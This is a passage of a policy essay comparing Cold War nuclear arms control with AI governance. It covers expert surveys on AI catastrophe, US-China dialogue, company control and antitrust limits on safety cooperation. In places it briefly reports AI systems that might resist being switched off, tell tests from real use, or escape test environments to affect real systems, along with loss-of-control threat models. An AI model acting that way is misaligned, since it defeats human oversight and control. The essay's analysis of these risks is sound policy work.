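The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Doctors followed the survivors, engineers mapped the damage, and hundreds of nuclear tests provided more data. By 1962 anyone could buy *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a US government handbook that came with a circular slide rule for working out what a bomb would do to a town. The distance at which blast knocks down a given kind of building grows with the cube root of the bomb's power, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys buildings ten times as far away. Doctors also knew roughly what dose of radiation would kill half the people who received it. Soviet scientists had data from their own tests and no reason to dispute these findings.

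Klyman and Piliero point out that nuclear governance was a response to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI had not caused mass deaths when they wrote.

Experts agreed on the damage nuclear weapons would do if someone used them, but they never agreed on how likely nuclear war was. Kennedy thought the odds during the missile crisis were between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put them at no more than one in a hundred. With AI, experts disagree about both the damage and the odds.

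Experts also missed what may be the worst effect. In 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents in summer, which they called nuclear winter. Soviet modellers reached similar results. Other American scientists soon predicted milder cooling, and researchers still disagree about how much soot the fires would produce and how long it would stay in the atmosphere. Gorbachev later said the models had been a great stimulus to him. But Kennedy and Khrushchev signed their agreements without knowing about nuclear winter, so governments can act on a danger before experts fully understand it.

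### The dispute over fallout

The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 made fallout a public issue. Fallout landed on the crew of the fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September, and on 64 people on the atoll of Rongelap, whom American forces evacuated two days later. Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests and vouched for their safety. He suggested that chemicals in the scattered coral, rather than radiation, had caused the fishermen's skin injuries. In February 1955 the commission acknowledged that about 7,000 square miles downwind had become so contaminated that survival there might have depended on leaving or taking shelter.

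After that, nobody could seriously deny that heavy fallout near a test was deadly. Scientists argued about the thin fallout that spread around the world. If harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest levels, a tiny dose will kill a few people when billions receive it. If the body can repair the damage below some threshold dose, the same fallout may kill nobody.

In June 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report that both supporters and opponents of nuclear testing could cite. Its geneticists concluded that any dose to the reproductive organs, however small, would cause some harmful mutations. They also estimated that over 30 years an average American would receive 4.3 roentgens from natural sources, about 3 from medical X-rays and about 0.1 from fallout if testing continued at the recent rate. The following year the geneticist Edward Lewis used data on bomb survivors,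 radiologists and patients treated with X-rays to argue in *Science* that leukaemia also rose in proportion to dose. Other scientists objected that most of these people had received far larger doses than anyone would get from fallout.

The United Nations had meanwhile set up a scientific committee with members from 15 countries, including both superpowers. Its first report, in August 1958, did not settle whether a threshold existed, and calculated leukaemia cases both with and without one. The committee voted down a Soviet proposal that the report conclude that tests should stop immediately, but its members agreed that ending the contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health.

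In public, the dispute became a contest between two famous scientists. In January 1958 Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, gave the UN a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, replied that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. The two debated on television that February. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee, suspecting that communists were behind the petition, demanded that Pauling name the people who had collected the signatures, and he refused.

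Teller and Pauling disagreed partly about biology and partly about how to describe a small risk. Suppose fallout gives each person 0.1 millisieverts in its worst year, and the lifetime risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, close to the figure radiation-protection bodies use today. Teller could call each person's added risk trivial, since it is only 1 in 200,000. Pauling could call the same risk serious, because in a world population of 3.2 billion it means 16,000 deaths from that year's exposure. The biological question was whether radiation is harmless below some threshold dose, in which case the number of deaths could be zero.

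Campaigners changed the debate most by measuring exposure. Strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions, behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk store the strontium in their bones and teeth. In December 1958 scientists and other residents of St. Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth, and eventually collected about 320,000. The physician Louise Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 in the teeth had risen through the early 1950s. Parents now had measurements of the strontium in children's teeth, though these could not show whether it had made any child ill.

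Teller testified against the test ban treaty in August 1963, and the Senate approved it anyway. Kennedy had already told Americans that the number of children with leukaemia or bone cancer might seem statistically small, but that this was "not a statistical issue". He could take that position because ending the fallout required little sacrifice. The laboratories could move their tests underground, so the government did not need to know whether fallout would kill thousands of people or none. Whether radiation is harmless below some threshold dose is still unresolved. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its reliance on the assumption that harm is proportional to dose.

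### What surveys of AI researchers show

AI researchers have no evidence equivalent to the baby teeth, so people often ask them how dangerous AI is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) is the best-known survey that asks for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more people but asked about their worries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) had panelists revise their estimates over three rounds after seeing one another's reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind the estimates.

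| Survey | When asked | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors of papers at leading AI venues | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16%, among the 1,321 who got this wording |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | The one thing that most worries you about AI | 3% named existential risk; 11% named malicious use |
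| Field | Published February 2025 | 111 researchers, engineers and students | Agreement with nine statements | 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% thought such risks overstated |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 experts | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from each of 24 risks | 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities; at least 10% for 18 of the 24 |

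In the first row, the mean is about three times the median because at least half the respondents gave 5% or less while enough others gave very high figures to pull up the average. Depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. When respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, the mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

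Some researchers reject the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who already believed in an existential threat. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited responded, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups did so at similar rates.

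O'Donovan and colleagues share Dietterich's objection and think asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty. They read their own 3% as a sign that most researchers see AI as a normal technology. Their question can't establish that, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. A further 4%, who were counted separately, named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control. The finding that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks is more informative. It is compatible with the earlier survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 48% of those who thought good outcomes were likelier than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

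The high figures from Saeri and colleagues partly reflect a low threshold for catastrophe, which they defined as anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya would come close to meeting that definition, though it would be far less severe than extinction. They also found that experts spread their estimates widely over different levels of harm, and concluded that the experts were less sure how large the harm would be than whether it would occur. Scientists in 1958 were in a similar position on heavy and light fallout.

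All of these researchers answered before 2026. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may be shifting, but different surveys reach different people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that an audience at a Harvard event, before the discussion began, in effect gave the same kind of disaster a 50.5% chance on average. People who attend such events are likely to be worried already.

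### Why informed people disagree

Field found that experts fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. Safety researchers' agreement that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI averaged 1.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.9 for academics.

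The least worried experts also knew the least about safety research. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field infers that better explanations might narrow the gap. But the causation could equally run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

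Better explanations may not be enough without better measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce conclusive evidence of danger that the whole field would accept.

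Even senior AI researchers disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the same line of research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance that AI leads to disaster as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun. It warns that people giving such estimates mean different things by disaster, from extinction to a permanent loss of power.

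In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and several better-known people backed him. Paul Christiano, who helped to found the field of AI safety, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). *The AI Risk Spectrum* had already given an older figure of 46% for Christiano, so his statement was striking for how soon he thought it could happen. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). His estimate covers the next ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

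In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman notes even higher estimates from other researchers, including 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. He is not persuaded, arguing that impressive results in mathematics do not by themselves show that general intelligence is accelerating under its own power. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to adopt even very capable AI slowly, as factories did electricity, which would leave time to find and fix its dangers.

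Klainerman's point bears on the main mechanism behind the short timelines, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI does the research that produces better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that this could compress years of progress into months and threaten human control. Its writers include Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). They concede that much is uncertain and write only that automated research "might soon" set off such an explosion. They and Klainerman could both be right about the present evidence, but they disagree about what to do before there is more of it.

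### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have tried to provide an agreed account of the evidence through the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, much as the UN committee did for fallout. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working for long periods without supervision. It also noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes their behaviour in tests less reassuring. It recorded that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

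Some of the evidence has since changed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, refers to documented cases in which leading models went beyond their test environments and affected real systems.

Like the UN report of 1958, the AI report lets governments agree on a description of the science without agreeing on policy. But in 1958 both superpowers sat on the committee and argued over the report's wording. Time reported that the United States, which had supported the first edition of the AI report, declined to back the second, while China backed it. Such a report is less useful for negotiations if one of the two main parties does not support it.

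### Which disagreement matters for an agreement

Experts can disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, how likely one is and when it might come. Which of these questions they need to settle depends on the agreement.

Two governments need only agree that something could go wrong to set up a hotline or report incidents. Most researchers in the surveys agree that it could, and governments give up little by adopting these measures. The likelihood of harm matters more when the remedy requires a larger sacrifice, as limiting the training of more capable AI would. Nobody has found a substitute for that training that would serve developers as well as underground testing served the weapons laboratories.

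*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how much the case for restraint depends on the assumed danger. If developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a rule that binds all the racers cuts the chance to 5.8%, a reduction of 69 percentage points. If full speed carries a 25% chance, the rule cuts it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 points. The smaller reduction would still justify large sacrifices. But many researchers' estimates are far below 25%, though most of those estimates do not assume development at full speed.

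At lower levels of risk, two governments could accept the same survey and reach opposite conclusions about whether to race. In the two-state illustration used earlier, suppose each racer contributes half of the total risk. If the total is 5%, the survey's median estimate, each state adds 2.5 percentage points and does better to race whatever its rival does. If the total is 16%, the mean estimate, each adds 8 points and does better to hold back if its rival also holds back.

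A disagreement about timing can have the same effect. Suppose two officials both think the chance of catastrophe is 20%, but one expects that risk to be spread over the next five years and the other over the next fifty. If an agreement takes five years to negotiate, the first official expects the world to face the full 20% risk in that time, while the second expects a risk of about 2% and can reasonably prefer to wait for better evidence. Both would give the same answer in a survey that asked only for a probability.

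Researchers' answers about timing are even less stable than their answers about danger. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same. Security practitioners seem to expect faster progress. Most of the 111 surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* thought systems with roughly human-level general abilities were a few years away.

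Agreement on all three points might still not produce restraint. When American AI companies appealed for a slowdown in September 2026, the US Treasury replied that the country couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Surveying AI researchers could not settle whether China would pause.

### How experts made arms control thinkable

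The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in a 1992 article, *The Emergence of Cooperation*, that experts made nuclear agreements possible by changing what governments thought they were negotiating about. In the late 1950s American strategists and scientists, many of them at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, developed the modern idea of arms control. Earlier diplomats had mostly talked about disarmament, which no great power was ready to accept. The strategists, including Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, proposed that enemies could keep their weapons and still cooperate to make war less likely. In their view, each side should be able to retaliate after an attack, and neither should build anything that threatened the other's ability to retaliate.

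Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share beliefs about how a problem works, what counts as evidence and what governments should try to achieve. Adler traced how members of this community, notably the science adviser Jerome Wiesner, joined Kennedy's administration, and how their ideas then reached Moscow. Much of the contact was at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had met since 1957.

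Missile defence is Adler's main example. In June 1967 Alexei Kosygin told Lyndon Johnson that defending one's people was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem. The American experts thought defences were dangerous, because a side that felt protected might be more willing to attack, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences on both sides.

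Sceptics can answer that Moscow had a simpler motive, the fear of losing a missile defence race to a richer and technically stronger rival. Both explanations can be true, because a government may adopt an argument when it becomes convenient. Adler still has to show that Soviet leaders would have chosen differently without the argument, which is hard to prove.

His account is encouraging for AI in one respect. The strategists had never observed a nuclear war, relied heavily on game theory and simulations, and did not agree on how likely war was. They could still say which weapons to limit because they shared a theory of what made war more likely. But their ideas took more than ten years to get from academic discussion into the 1972 treaty, and people who expect an intelligence explosion within a few years do not think there is that much time.

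### American and Chinese scientists

The nearest counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. Hinton and Bengio have taken part, as have Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. They cited Cold War scientific cooperation as their precedent. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called on governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

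Some of the Chinese participants are close to their government. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and official Chinese safety guidance published in September 2025 lists loss of control among the risks of AI. So influential people in both countries accept that the danger is possible. They have not yet produced an equivalent of Schelling's theory, which two rivals could use to work out which AI systems make both of them less safe and how much of each they could keep. A negotiator would need to know what to count or limit, which a list of forbidden behaviours does not specify.

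No one knows how closely Chinese and American researchers agree, either. O'Donovan and colleagues conducted their survey only in English, and just 8% of respondents who named a country worked in China. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, but where people studied is a poor guide to what Beijing's advisers think. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying experts in both countries about the risks and the remedies. It predicts many contradictory answers now and more agreement as the risks become clearer.

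A warning from only one country's experts can deepen suspicion. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. That September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the American appeals a "Cold War tactic". American officials had similarly suspected Pauling's petition of serving Moscow, because the Soviet Union was publicly demanding a halt to testing.

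## Who controlled the weapons, who controls AI, and who can bind a state

An agreement is of little use unless the people who sign it can make their own side comply. Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to this in 1962, because their governments owned the weapons and a few men made the decisions. Even so, during the crisis a submarine captain, two pilots, some air-defence officers and an ally all did things that could have started a war that neither leader ordered. An American president who wanted to promise restraint on AI would start with much less control, because private companies build the country's leading models.

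### A small circle in 1962 and 1963

Kennedy discussed the crisis with about a dozen advisers but told fewer of them about the trade over the missiles in Turkey. On the evening of 27 October, eight men joined him in the Oval Office and settled what his brother Robert would tell the Soviet ambassador. They agreed to tell nobody else. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not in the room. Two days later the ambassador brought Robert a letter from Khrushchev that put the trade in writing. Robert handed it back, saying that such a document could ruin his own chances of running for president one day. The Soviets settled for a spoken promise and kept it secret.

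No opposition party or free press could attack the deal, but Khrushchev needed the support of the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee. It removed him two years later, and some of his critics held Cuba against him.

The test ban also began in a small group. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen drafted the American University speech with little of the usual review by the State and Defense departments. During the Moscow talks, Kennedy let only a handful of officials outside the White House read the cables from his negotiator, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were not among them.

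The state monopoly on nuclear weapons rested partly on law. Private companies did much of the work. Boeing built the Minuteman missile, and a subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T ran Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government ownership of the bombs and the material inside them, so a contractor could not sell a warhead or decide when to announce a new one. The act also made information about weapon design secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person had no connection to the government.

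### What the two leaders did not control

On 27 October the leaders' control failed in several places at once. American destroyers dropped small depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, only to make it surface. Washington had described this signal to Moscow a few days earlier, but the submarine commanders later said that the description never reached them. National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme heat and equipment breakdowns on the submarines near the quarantine line, and calls it reckless to have armed them with nuclear torpedoes. The captain of B-59 could not ask Moscow whether war had begun while he was underwater, and Moscow had no remote lock on his nuclear torpedo.

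In the best-known account, the captain was ready to fire until Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, helped calm him. Arkhipov was on board only because the brigade's staff happened to be travelling in that submarine. He described the encounter in a 1997 talk at a Moscow conference, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He recalled that after the submarine surfaced, aircraft passed just above the conning tower with searchlights on and cannon firing. The National Security Archive interprets the talk as implicitly confirming that the captain could have used the torpedo that night. How close the captain came to firing is uncertain, because there are few witness accounts and they differ.

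The same day, an American U-2 flew from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect debris from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard for the pilot, Charles Maultsby, to navigate by the stars, and he strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. The American fighters sent to escort him home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a bomber.

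A Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals on the island gave the order without Moscow's approval after failing to reach their commander. The defence minister later told them they had been too hasty. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that week to bomb the missile site responsible if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy held off.

Khrushchev had even less control over Fidel Castro, who learned of the Soviet withdrawal from the news. Castro refused to let United Nations inspectors into Cuba, although Khrushchev had accepted inspection as part of the settlement. The Americans had to count the missiles from ships and aircraft as Soviet freighters carried them away, and the freighters' crews pulled back the covers so the missiles could be seen. Kennedy had made his promise not to invade Cuba conditional on inspections there, so he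 never turned it into a formal guarantee.

Kennedy was also bargaining over weapons he did not know about. Soviet nuclear warheads arrived in Cuba on 4 October and stayed until 1 December, and according to the National Security Archive, American intelligence never detected them. Some were for short-range weapons that Castro hoped to keep. The Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan falsely told him that Soviet law forbade handing them over.

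These failures suggest that neither leader was in full command during the 1962 crisis. But both controlled events much better over weeks than over hours. Once orders arrived, Soviet batteries held their fire, and Soviet forces withdrew the missiles and then the warheads. An agreement such as the test ban needs this slower kind of control. Short-term loss of control was mostly a reason to want an agreement, and it helps explain why the hotline appealed to both sides.

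AI agents that take unauthorised actions could create the same short-term problem. The US government's slower control over AI is also in doubt.

### Two-thirds of the Senate

The test ban, unlike the trade over Turkey, needed the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on four conditions: an active programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better detection of foreign tests. Kennedy accepted the conditions and repeated his assurances in a letter to the Senate's leaders. On 24 September 1963 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. It needed 66 votes, so 15 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it.

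Kennedy won the comfortable margin in the Senate partly through concessions. His promises to the Joint Chiefs help explain why underground testing sped up after the treaty. He had also doubted that the Senate would accept a complete ban with as few inspections as Khrushchev was offering.

Later presidents had less success in the Senate. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty limiting long-range weapons in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to delay its vote, which never took place. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48.

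American presidents can leave treaties far more easily than they can join them. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Donald Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. A president can also avoid the Senate when making a deal, by signing an executive agreement like the hotline memorandum, but the next president can drop it just as easily. China's government would therefore have reason to doubt that an American promise on AI would last, even if every American company obeyed it.

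### What Washington can make AI companies do

The table compares control of nuclear weapons in 1962 with control of the most capable AI models at the end of 2026.

| | Nuclear weapons, 1962 | Leading AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds them | Government laboratories and their contractors | Private companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Who owns them | Governments | The companies, or anyone with a copy of an open-weight model |
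| Who first learns what a new one can do | Governments | The company that trained it |
| Who can order a halt | The head of government | The company, or a government with the legal power |
| Whether anyone can recall them | Yes | Closed models yes, open-weight models no |

A president cannot simply order American companies to stop. Harry Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. Some laws do give presidents power over industry. In October 2023 Joe Biden used one, the Defense Production Act, to make companies report training runs that used more than 10^26 computing operations. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

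Trump has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, after a series of security incidents, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company is supposed to monitor its models, have a separate internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. The accord creates no legal requirements, although it says laws might eventually make sense.

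Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The administration is therefore partly choosing not to regulate, and a different president or a worse incident could change that. But for now Trump could offer Beijing little more than a promise that the companies could abandon.

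Several U.S. states have gone further than the federal government. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report such incidents, and an Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, because it applies only to those with revenue above $500 million. States can't offer these rules to China in return for anything, because the Constitution forbids them to make treaties.

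The US government has the most control over AI through chips, but so far it has mainly used that control against China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. American companies can still buy as many chips as they can afford. The government can also attach conditions to the AI it buys, but a company with plenty of other customers can decline the contract.

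### Beijing's stronger hold and the models nobody can recall

Chinese leaders need no equivalent of the Senate's consent, and they have shown that they will discipline even the largest technology companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators in public. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion.

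This gives Xi Jinping more power to make companies comply, but it doesn't make his promises more believable abroad, because a leader who can impose a limit by private instruction can lift it the same way. China has no independent courts or opposition legislators to expose the change. In the United States, a company that thought a treaty was hurting it would probably sue or complain to the press, which would at least show that the government was enforcing the treaty.

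Beijing's control over its companies doesn't extend to copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The best open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If that gap holds, a government that decides a newly released model is too dangerous may have only a few months before anyone can download something similar.

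People are adopting Chinese models quickly. Yang reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models, Chinese models rose from a small share of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Some of that traffic goes to models hosted by their makers, so it only roughly indicates how many copies exist. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work, and warned that removing them later would take years. Such a rule could protect American agencies but would not affect copies elsewhere.

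Beijing could still stop Chinese companies from releasing their next models, but so far it has left room for such releases. The export controls it proposed in October 2026 covered 23 AI technologies but exempted anything already public through open-source releases and offered simpler licensing for future open-source releases. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover the most capable unreleased models, but it would do little about the models already on other people's computers.

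### A secret that two companies found

In late 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

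Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency, said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partners through classified channels. He confirmed that it was new and valid but referred questions about who had made it to the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). American officials had announced publicly the day before, on 2 December, that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting encryption now in use. The statement on the NSA's website opens by praising America's long lead in advanced technology.

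The announcement caused some confusion. Officials said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on those newer standards. Bitcoin fell sharply. The companies and the White House then coordinated their statements to calm people, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

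A flaw in widely used encryption could let anyone who knows about it read other people's secrets or forge their signatures. Intelligence agencies have looked for such flaws for decades and usually keep the ones they find secret. In this case, two companies found them first and chose whom to tell. If someone had thought up a new nuclear bomb design in 1962, the Atomic Energy Act would have made it secret automatically. American law has no such rule for cryptography.

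Anthropic had already made the opposite choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, which made publishing them much safer. In September, OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. Company executives made all of these decisions, which may have been sensible.

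In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) objects to how few people could judge the December decision. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, had published one short statement without technical details. Academic cryptographers were mostly silent, and Soghoian understood that those who knew the facts had sworn secrecy. That left the NSA as the best source, though many cryptographers distrust it. Secrecy is useful while people replace vulnerable software, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether the government will use the weaknesses for spying in the meantime.

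The episode is fairly reassuring about cooperation between companies and their own government. Both companies reported the problem quickly and accepted advice on timing. They also had good reasons to cooperate, because their own systems relied on vulnerable encryption that they plan to replace by mid-2027. A discovery that made a company money or embarrassed it would be a harder test.

Cooperation with a rival government would be harder. If Beijing asked for a promise that nobody would exploit the flaws, Trump could make it for the NSA, but he would also need two companies to keep their methods from thieves and their own staff. Other developers might find the same flaws, as two had already done independently. Kennedy did not have to account for what private companies knew about Soviet codes when he negotiated with Moscow.

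### Why rival companies hesitate to agree among themselves

If governments won't impose limits, the companies could try to agree on them among themselves. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies for allegedly making an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

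The plaintiffs argue that customers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress for rules or an exemption. They object to competitors privately agreeing to slow down. Under American antitrust law, a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage suffered.

A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, holding that Congress, not the engineers, had to decide whether competition was too dangerous. In a 1940 case over petrol prices, the Court found that federal officials' approval did not protect companies unless Congress had authorised the officials to give it. The White House Accord asks its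 signatories to meet regularly and set safety standards, so their lawyers will have to monitor those discussions.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the industry didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

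The suit could easily fail. The plaintiffs have to prove that the executives made an agreement, and four people endorsing an idea in public may not be enough. They would also struggle to show how much a subscriber lost. But even a weak case can deter a company if it could lead to years of litigation and the disclosure of internal messages. The law gives the companies a reason to turn to governments, which can require all of them to slow down without the companies having to agree among themselves. Trump had rejected their calls for regulation earlier that month.

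### How a treaty can reach private factories

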